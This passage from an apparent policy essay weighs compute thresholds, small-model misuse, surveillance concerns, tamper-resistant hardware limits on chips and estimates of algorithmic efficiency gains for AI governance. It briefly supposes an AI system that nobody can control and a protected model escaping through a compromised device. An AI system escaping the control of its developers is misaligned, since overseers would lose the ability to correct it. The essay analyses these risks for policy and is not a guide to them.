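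It is hard to tell whether the head start prevented serious harm. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become public in April. "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reports of hacks, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps to the original view but is less comfortable with it and now expects an expensive period of repair.

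The absence of a disaster by then could mean that Glasswing worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had suggested. The disclosures are equally ambiguous, because each shows both that software was vulnerable and that someone was trying to repair it.

### Dangers that a lead may not reduce

In hacking, defenders benefit from having a better model than their attackers. A better model helps less if X is an ability such as designing a pathogen, because the small developer in the example still acquires X in year 5, however far ahead the large developer is by then. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

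Screening DNA orders could still help, since even a very good design is useless to someone who can't make it. But the screening would have to be in place before the capability spread, and stay effective for as long as people could use the capability. A longer lead gives governments more time to set up screening, but it doesn't make the capability safer.

The largest developers may also not be the first to encounter a danger. It could appear in a small, specialised model that compute controls might miss. Pilz and colleagues give the example of models that predict how viruses interact with their hosts. Even in large models, some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release, when the critical period is already over.

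This approach would have even more difficulty dealing with an AI system that nobody can control. The developer could not safely use the system for defence, and a responsible company that declined to release it would only delay someone less careful from training another. Companies that put safety ahead of new capabilities might also lose some of their lead.

Pilz and colleagues accept that oversight and defence may both be inadequate against such systems, or against any capability that lets individuals do great harm. Governments might then have to restrict the development of these models, for instance by imposing moratoria on particular areas of research. Since nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will favour attackers, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare such restrictions in advance. Barnett calls for similar preparation, but expects that governments will need to use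 it.

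## The case against controlling ordinary computers

MIRI's researchers and Pilz and colleagues disagree about timing, but both would let governments restrict AI development if the danger became great enough. Other writers oppose controlling computing power, especially in ordinary computers. Some think compute is a poor measure of danger. Others point out that small models already cause harm that no practical limit on compute could prevent. Still others fear a state able to inspect every computer more than they fear the models. These arguments don't depend on one another. Most of these writers had rules for large models in mind, so their arguments need some care when applied to a gaming PC.

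### Compute as a measure of danger

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to capture. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. On a public leaderboard for language models, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

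A model's parameter count does not determine its training compute, though, because a small model trained on a lot of data can take more FLOP than a large one trained on little. Hooker's leaderboard figures are therefore better evidence that capable models now fit on home computers than that people could train them there.

A model can also improve after regulators have counted its training compute. Users can have it reason step by step, or generate several answers and keep the best. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that defends thresholds, many improvements made after the main training run raise performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raise it more than a twentyfold increase would. The FLOP count also doesn't reflect safety training, so two models with the same count get the same rating even if only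 one of them refuses dangerous requests.

Hooker's clearest example comes from biology. President Biden's executive order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM used six times that many operations but did not appear any riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

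Hooker also doubts that anyone can work out where to set a threshold. Scaling laws, the equations that relate compute to a model's performance, are poor at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made an economic argument the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, but banks still want to grow, whereas AI companies already try to cut compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball argued that if governments raise the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities without oversight, and if they leave it alone, it will eventually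 cover much of the industry. He did not consider lowering it, which a lasting ban on a given capability would require and which would bring ordinary computers under the rule.

Later work supports part of this critique. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns to compute will bring models built on small budgets close to the best ones. In MIT Sloan's account, Lynch expects many people to have very strong models before long, after a brief "governance window" in which large organisations still lead. But the paper's mathematical model assumes that developers keep training for the same text-prediction task, so it leaves out gains from new kinds of training. Hooker has since written *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach, an investor who blogs about AI spending, noted that it appeared while the largest cloud companies were committing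 another $500 billion to GPUs, and thought Hooker would prove either very early or very publicly wrong. The largest developers were still ahead in 2026, though often by only a few months. So far, compute has been a poor guide to which developers can match an existing capability, though it has better predicted which will reach a new one.

Defenders of thresholds concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) still calls it the most suitable initial filter. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Models above the threshold would face closer examination. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that regulators can raise the threshold whenever a new generation of models turns out to be harmless.

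This is a good answer for a rule that requires reports or tests, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the line only has to do some extra work. It is a weaker answer for a ban, where crossing the line is itself the offence. A filter also has to let most models through. Two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had done so by the time the law journal article appeared. A limit low enough to matter on home computers would flag far more runs than any regulator could examine.

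### Harm from small models

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines what people can already do with models that fit on consumer devices. Puri, a researcher at RAND, defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In data on more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for a modest benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year.

Puri then estimated the computing power behind four kinds of campaign, using real cases to set the scale:

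- email fraud, modelled on a 2015 case that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million;
- extortion with fake nude images, modelled on the DeepNude app of 2019;
- telephone fraud with cloned voices;
- political disinformation, modelled on a network of automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on Brexit.

For each campaign, Puri calculated how much processing the necessary text, images or speech would take under many assumptions, then widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions. A single chip could handle much of the range for every campaign, whether it was Nvidia's V100, an old data-centre processor, or the M2 Ultra, which Apple sells in desktop computers. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than even the highest estimates required. US export rules covered neither chip.

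Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out such campaigns. Other researchers have tested parts of the task. In one experiment a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in another people recognised AI-generated faces only about 60% of the time. But the fraudsters of 2015 and the Twitter network managed without language models. The estimates show that the need for computing power would not stop a similar campaign today, but not how much harm AI would add.

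Puri argues that lowering the limits on compute would not solve the problem, because legitimate work often needs more compute than the campaigns do. By Puri's estimates, this was true of all five ordinary uses of AI in the comparison. Not all of these estimates are convincing. Puri estimates that transcribing a day of conversations at a 20-person call centre takes 10 to 100 trillion FLOP, which an H100 could perform in about a tenth of a second. That seems far too little for 160 hours of speech. The comparison is more persuasive for heavier work, such as predicting the structures of 559 proteins, which Puri puts at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even that would take one H100 no more than 17 minutes at full speed. A limit strict enough to prevent these frauds would therefore stop a great deal of ordinary research.

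Supporters of a ban can reply that they never meant it to prevent fraud. Transformer says that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as fake sexual images, which need other remedies. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent human extinction, and the law journal article says that small general-purpose models have not yet posed extreme risks.

The distinction is less clear for specialised models. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-design model that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Making a weapon takes more than a list of molecules, but the case shows that a small model can contribute to a serious danger as well as to a common crime. Puri likewise notes that designing a pathogen with AI might need little compute, whereas mass surveillance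 and drone swarms become more harmful with scale, so limits on compute would be more effective against them.

### Surveillance and control over access

To find out whether a PC is training a banned model, an authority would need some way to see what the PC is doing. It could use the same access to look for forbidden books or political opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part I* illustrates the options with an imaginary invention, cheap glasses that see through clothes and walls. People could accept the loss of privacy, they could line their homes and underwear with lead, or the state could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. Only the ban requires an authority that can inspect everyone, and the more widespread and inconspicuous the technology, the more intrusive that authority has to be.

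An authority that decides who may compute can also deny useful tools to its rivals. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Ball made this argument against the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Ball said researchers can't establish whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. That group, possibly a worldwide cartel of governments, would hold a monopoly. Ball also expected established industries to use a powerful regulator against competition, for example by demanding proof that a new model would not eliminate jobs.

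Disputes over access had become practical by 2026. In a June essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball objected that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert questioned why anyone elsewhere in the world would let one American company or government control their relationship to AI. Both were discussing leading models that run in data centres. Requiring similar permission for home computers would also limit what individuals could run for themselves.

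Such powers might outlast the danger that justified them. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI) distinguishes moratoria that governments soon lift, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, from those they make permanent law. He considers an indefinite pause on AI plausible and probably harmful on balance. *AI pause will likely backfire* goes further, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level. Ball worried in an interview with 80,000 Hours that early attempts to control AI could lock the world into the outcome people wanted to avoid.

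None of these writers shows how likely such a tyranny is, which makes the argument hard to weigh against an equally uncertain risk of extinction. Tegmark answers that some technologies are too dangerous to leave unregulated until the first accident. Governments already forbid private citizens to own hydrogen bombs, and a university physicist can't simply start experimenting with plutonium. Tegmark would require AI companies to show independent experts that a system's risks are acceptable, as drug makers do, a rule that wouldn't need a legal definition of superintelligence.

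That comparison suits large developers better than it suits home users. Plutonium is scarce and has few everyday uses, so a state can control it without entering many homes. A company that wants to sell a model has to apply for approval, but someone training one in secret does not. The surveillance objection is therefore modest when inspectors visit a few hundred data centres but very serious when they must check millions of PCs. Scher and colleagues share much of this concern.

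### What the critics would do instead

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, wants governments to write clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and leave companies free to work within them. Providers might check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do, and watch for unusual patterns of use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that rules should depend on what a system is for, because a small model in a sensitive role can do as much harm as a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue instead that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, a position close to that of Pilz and colleagues.

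Identity checks work only when a provider runs the model for the user, so they cannot stop someone who has downloaded the weights. Prosecutors can still charge that person with fraud or hacking, but usually only after the harm is done. Ball would also rely on lawsuits, but concedes that they cannot deal with the worst cases, because a company that helped cause a pandemic could pay only a fraction of the damage, which might reach $100 trillion.

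Critics therefore also want to make the targets of attack harder to harm. Stout expects security to depend on defensive AI spreading to companies and eventually to individuals, and warns that a system of licensed inspectors could slow that spread. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) says that defenders need access to models comparable to those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Companies that signed or published such letters have a commercial interest in the outcome, as does Ball, who had joined OpenAI by July 2026. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. People who oppose controls on computers do not necessarily support releasing every model's weights.

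Puri also supports defences such as better public education and software that detects cloned voices but, like Pilz and colleagues, doubts that they would be enough against an engineered pathogen. Ball would control physical bottlenecks in biology, which are easier to regulate than software. Ball worked on federal policies to have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and thinks AI makes these policies more urgent. Unlike a limit on home computers, screening affects few people and works whichever model produced the design. However, it offers no protection against hacking, which needs no special materials, and little against an AI system that nobody can control.

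MIRI answers that governments can avoid mass inspection by acting while data centres are the only computers that need controlling, and Barnett considers the burden of doing so small. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* agrees that governments have leverage because AI currently depends on large amounts of compute, but it regards both the feasibility and the desirability of restraint as hard questions.

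Early action avoids home inspections only if the compute needed for dangerous AI then stops falling, or falls slowly enough for other safeguards to mature. Otherwise, governments would still have to decide later whether to inspect homes, with an enforcement agency already in place. The extra years could still be worth a great deal to someone worried mainly about extinction. But someone worried mainly about state power would see the agency as part of the problem, because extending its reach to PCs would be easier than creating a new agency to police them.

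## The case for building limits into every device

Governments could enforce AI limits on home computers without inspecting homes if chipmakers built those limits into the hardware. Each device would block forbidden work, and nobody would have to see what else its owner did. If individuals could one day cause mass harm with home computers, governments could use the years before then to develop this hardware.

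### "Easy nukes" and preventive policing

The underlying argument comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In this "easy nukes" scenario, governments could ban physics research, but the method would leak or others would rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Harsh punishment would not deter everyone.

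Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that these people would very probably devastate civilisation. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

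Because threats don't deter such people, Bostrom argues that states would need "preventive policing", the ability to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. In an extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, but he does not estimate what the system would cost today.

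Building such a system would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but warns that this could make oppression more likely. He leaves open whether a discovery that dangerous will ever be made and whether the surveillance would be worth its risks.

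Dangerous home computing would resemble easy nukes because the equipment is already everywhere. But chipmakers can design a processor that blocks certain computations, while nobody can make a window pane that is useless in a bomb. A limit inside the computer would also intrude less than Bostrom's surveillance tag, because it would restrict one activity without recording the rest of a person's life.

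### What a device would have to do

The most detailed designs are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can examine all the data and instructions that pass between them. In the original concept, by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, the device would apply its rules automatically and report nothing. No authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

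A device like this would first have to prove which software it was running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and designs the chip to start only if its firmware, the lowest-level software, has a valid digital signature. In a process called attestation, the chip can then use its key to sign a statement about its software, and someone else can check that statement.

The device would then have to recognise or limit forbidden work. For a cap on training compute, the guarantee processor would count the FLOP used to produce each intermediate result and attach a signed record. If several devices trained one model together, their processors would add up the records and block any step that would take the total over the cap. An owner could prove that a model had stayed below the cap without revealing anything else about it. Other designs classify workloads by signals such as power use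 and memory traffic. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

The built-in limits have to withstand an owner who tries to remove them. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign valid statements. A stricter version would also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

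The rules would also have to change as algorithms improve. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners might have to install an update every three months, for example, or the guarantee processor would stop the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design in which the device would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it.

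### What exists for data centres and for homes

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, mostly for data centres. Much less exists for consumer devices. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor how people use them.

| Function | Data-centre chips | Consumer devices |
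|---|---|---|
| Proving which software is running | Nvidia's H100 has a built-in key, signed firmware and attestation | Phones and game consoles check signatures; some devices have secure areas that protect particular programs |
| Counting FLOP | The H100 has counters meant for debugging; tamper-resistant ones need more research | No trustworthy version |
| Classifying workloads | 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, where cloud providers cooperate | No cloud provider to collect the data |
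| Resisting physical tampering | Designs for AI limits, but no tested hardware | No version for AI limits |
| Stopping when a licence expires | Designs for AI limits; Intel already sells chip features by licence | No version for AI limits |

Even existing security features rely on the chip being kept in a guarded building. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud customers who share a machine, but these protections do not defend the GPU against physical attack. AI companies will also pay for secure chips in data centres to protect their models from theft, while the buyer of a gaming card gains little from a component that restricts it.

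Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. That includes one to four years for design, followed by the time until older chips become too slow to matter. The second period doesn't apply to home hardware. A data-centre chip becomes irrelevant to the frontier as larger clusters of newer chips replace it, but better algorithms make an old gaming card more useful every year for reaching a fixed, forbidden capability.

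The crossing-time formula shows how much this matters. In the earlier invented example, training needs a million times what one device delivers in a year, and a combined gain of 4 a year brings it within reach of a new device in ten years. Suppose algorithms account for a factor of 3 and hardware for the rest, and every device sold after the next four years has the mechanism. The last devices without it would be about 3.2 times as fast as today's. They could do the training after about 11.5 years, when they would be seven or eight years old and many would still work. Governments would therefore have to start well before home computers became dangerous. Bostrom makes the same argument about the timing of surveillance.

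### An owner with unlimited time

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection against tampering does not have to be perfect. For companies and criminal groups, it only has to make tampering cost more than obeying the rules. For states, it has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections. Tampering with chips one at a time is slow, so even a state would struggle to modify the thousands it needs for a large training run.

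That reasoning fails if one device is enough. The owner of a home computer can tamper with it in private for years, and evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody looks for it. Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEGs to need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors to need a register of owners and locations. For home computers, this would bring back the visits that built-in limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

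A supporter can reply that an imperfect barrier would still stop most people. If only one in a thousand of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's example could defeat it, about eight could still carry out an attack. Civilisation could survive eight attacks that each destroyed a city, but perhaps not eight engineered pandemics. One person who trained a forbidden model could also increase the risk by giving copies to anyone with an older, unrestricted machine.

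### Forbidden and permitted work look alike

A FLOP counter is the most promising way to limit training because it does not need to identify what a program is for. At the crossing time, training the model on one device would take a year of continuous computing, which a counter could distinguish from most home use. But fine-tuning with 1% of that compute would take less than four days, and getting an answer from a finished model might take seconds. A cap low enough to prevent either would also block much ordinary computing.

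Classifiers could look for more specific patterns, but the 95% accuracy in the table was measured on users who were not trying to disguise their work. Even modest error rates would be a problem at this scale. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, 100 million PCs each running one such job a day would produce five million false alarms daily. Some uses also differ only in intent. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip running a search for software flaws cannot determine whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

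Designers could avoid part of this problem by reversing the rule, so that devices ran only approved programs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular AI models and other common software as safe, so users would need a licence only for other work. Many people would notice little difference, since game consoles and iPhones already restrict what they can run. But people who own those devices can buy an ordinary PC when they want more freedom. If the rule covered every device, they would lose that option, and students and hobby programmers would need permission to run their own code. Authorities could also approve a model by mistake, because its dangers may become clear only after its release.

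### Who writes the rules

A device that accepts new rules will enforce whatever its authorised rule-makers send, including a ban on encryption or on a political party's software. The surveillance objection therefore applies to built-in limits even if the device reports nothing. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse" and propose safeguards. Rival governments would have to approve each change jointly, and outside experts could examine the open-source design for hidden controls. A permanent set of basic rights would keep some computing legal however the other rules changed.

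Joint approval would make it harder for one government to pursue its own political aims, but it would not protect people from restrictions that all the governments wanted. Making the permanent rights impossible for any update to remove also means that updates cannot reliably fix mistakes in them.

Dalrymple's concept also included limits on future rules, so that no update could, for example, make devices report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could include such limits. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to check, and write nearly perfect firmware at the first attempt. Governments might also refuse to bind themselves. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the concept is probably to let devices prove what they have done, without forced updates.

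A system that only verifies would protect owners better, but it depends on punishing people who break the rules or refuse to provide proof. Bostrom's argument begins with people whom punishment does not deter. To stop them, the device has to block the work, which requires the powers that make the system easy to abuse.

Bostrom replies that a carefully designed system, begun in a calm period, might prevent a government from building a more oppressive one after a catastrophe. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system, and giving each official only the information they need. It is uncertain whether these safeguards would last, and Bostrom leaves that question to further research.

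### Why the designers would exempt home computers

The researchers behind flexHEGs do not recommend putting them in every device. The third part of their study, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), concludes that consumer GPUs could probably be exempt. They doubt that anyone will ever train near-frontier models across large numbers of home computers. Like Pilz and colleagues, they expect those with the most compute to stay ahead and develop defences. Petrie and colleagues would let small enough clusters operate even without a licence, and call restrictions on small-scale computing "largely futile" because determined people could always find some unrestricted hardware.

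The exemption also depends on keeping powerful models away from criminals. FlexHEGs could encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on approved devices with the developer's safeguards in place. Simpler versions already run on consumer hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes DistilLock, which keeps a company's model inside a secure area of the user's device. The user can train another model on its outputs without access to its weights.

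This protects only weights that developers keep secret. It does nothing about models trained at home or weights that are already public. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, one compromised flexHEG device might be enough for a protected model to escape, as Aarne and Petrie note.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that if small amounts of computing did become a serious threat, a small tax on chips that can run any software or connect at high speed would encourage manufacturers to make most consumer AI chips more like game consoles. But they think recalling existing cards would probably be impractical, so stricter limits on new ones would do little to stop malicious users. They would rely on police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, to find them. If a single attack could devastate civilisation, the police would have to find malicious users before they acted, which would require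 something close to Bostrom's preventive policing.

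## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

All the approaches described so far depend on how long dangerous training will keep needing a data centre. Scher and colleagues assume that compute requirements fall threefold each year. At that rate, their treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. It would have to drop that far in less than one year at 20× a year and in about six years at 1.6×, and published estimates cover that whole range.

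Estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Later developers can copy published methods and train on the first model's answers. Other researchers try to estimate how much the leading models would improve from better algorithms if compute stayed the same. Nobody can observe that directly, because developers keep buying more compute. Catch-up progress is the more relevant measure here because it determines when a capability reaches smaller machines.

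### Four estimates

The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The study covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

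The equation also treats all developers as equally skilled at any one date. But those with the most compute often have the best methods too, so it is hard to tell which of the two made a model better. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out this flaw, and Ho accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that it could mean the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower.

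Individual benchmarks are a poor guide to long trends because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale covering 179 models. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed that capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

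C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share methods and data. It averaged 0.168 across Meta's three Llama families. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore match last year's capability while reducing ln(*F*) by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which divides the compute *F* by e^1.77, or roughly 6.

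This result depends heavily on *k*, and the estimate of *k* comes from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone implies 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20×, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range is 1× to 50×.

Scher used a more direct method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For capability levels five points apart on Artificial Analysis' index, Scher took the models that had reached each level and kept only those that had used less training compute than every earlier one. Scher then fitted a straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to estimate the yearly fall at each level. The compute estimates came from Epoch AI and covered models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16× a year, while an average that gave more weight to levels with more data was nearly 60×. After considering other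 evidence, Scher settled on 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method, though they considered it less reliable than their own. Its results ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. By February 2026 Ho's best guess was also 10×, including post-training.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
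| Ho's 2024 study | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Equation fitted to all models; pre-training only | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Single capability scale; effect of compute taken from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | About 80 models, 2023–2025 | Lines through the cheapest models at each level | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Earlier estimates | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

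A thousandfold reduction would take more than six years at 3×, three years at 10× and a little over two at 20×. But the estimates do not strictly contradict one another, since all four ranges include 2× to 6×. The rate may also have changed. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though their test for accelerations often gives false alarms. The oldest estimate uses no data from after that date.

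### How a few models can distort the line

Scher's method is easy to understand, but a single model that used unusually much or little compute can change the result enormously. The line for 45 points on the index begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with perhaps a tenth of the compute. xAI had probably used far more compute than that level required, so the gap doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement in one week. The line for 45 points fell by about 30,000× a year, while the line for 50 points fell by 2×. Epoch AI gives a similar example. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month, that reduction would imply a yearly fall of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

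GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass each of the four lowest levels, because weaker models that probably passed some of them earlier lack a score or a compute estimate. The lines for those levels therefore start too high and fall too steeply. Looking for the model that used the least compute also tends to select models whose compute was underestimated. Because of a few such errors, an early version of Scher's analysis gave a decline of 200× a year.

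Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were responsible for most of the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated catch-up progress. Even so, Shah agreed that 3× was too low.

Benchmarks may overstate how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling, because developers train their models to do well on popular tests. A new small model may match an old large one on those tests without matching it at other work. Test questions also leak into training data over time. Scher's index makes the problem worse by including recent kinds of test, such as using software tools, that nobody was training for in 2023.

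Newer models may also need less compute to train because they use more when they answer. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, did better with 7.8 × 10²³, which is equivalent to a 46× fall per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index. Scher doubts this matters much for dangerous uses, because running a model for longer still costs little compared with what an attacker might spend.

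Other comparisons suggest slower progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, and Epoch AI infers from this an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. The cost of running a model of fixed quality is falling at a similar pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that this cost falls 3.2× a year for open-weight models on a set of difficult science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

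### Improvements that work best at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in every training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that for the most important methods, the share varies between runs. The researchers trained modern transformers and LSTMs, the network design that was common before the transformer, at a range of small sizes.

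The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Between these two points, the advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The 6.3 and 26 figures come from the paper's first version, which Epoch AI cites. In the revised version, the figure at the smaller scale is about 7.9 with every improvement tested included.

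Gundlach and colleagues express the efficiency gain from a new method as a function *f*(C). If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/*f*(C). *f* grows with C whenever the new method benefits more from extra compute than the old one, though earlier studies treated it as a constant.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget they assign to leading models in 2023. At that size, the transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. A second scale-dependent improvement came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this gave a further 3.7× gain. The other improvements tested added only 2.6× in total. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP,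 the total gain over the decade might be only 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to better hardware.

The many smaller improvements also save less compute in combination than their inventors' results suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them from a transformer one at a time, the separate effects implied that the four together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.4. Removing all four at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3.

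Scale dependence can make progress appear where there is none. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers only built larger versions of the same type of transformer each year, the models would seem to become 63% more efficient annually when measured against LSTMs, but would show no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the 2024 study's figure is mostly an artefact of this kind. He guesses that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have raised compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

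This would help a ban. If future improvements resemble the transformer, each will save less compute as the amount needed for a forbidden capability falls. The algorithmic gain *a* in the crossing-time formula would then shrink over time, and the crossing would come later than a constant rate implies.

The evidence for this has serious weaknesses. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about leading models require extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude, and the scale dependence might be different at larger sizes. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also did not experiment with data quality or post-training.

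The study also ends in 2023. Almost all the models in Scher's data were already transformers, so if Scher's figures are roughly right, the switch from LSTMs cannot explain most of the recent fall in the compute needed to reach a given score.

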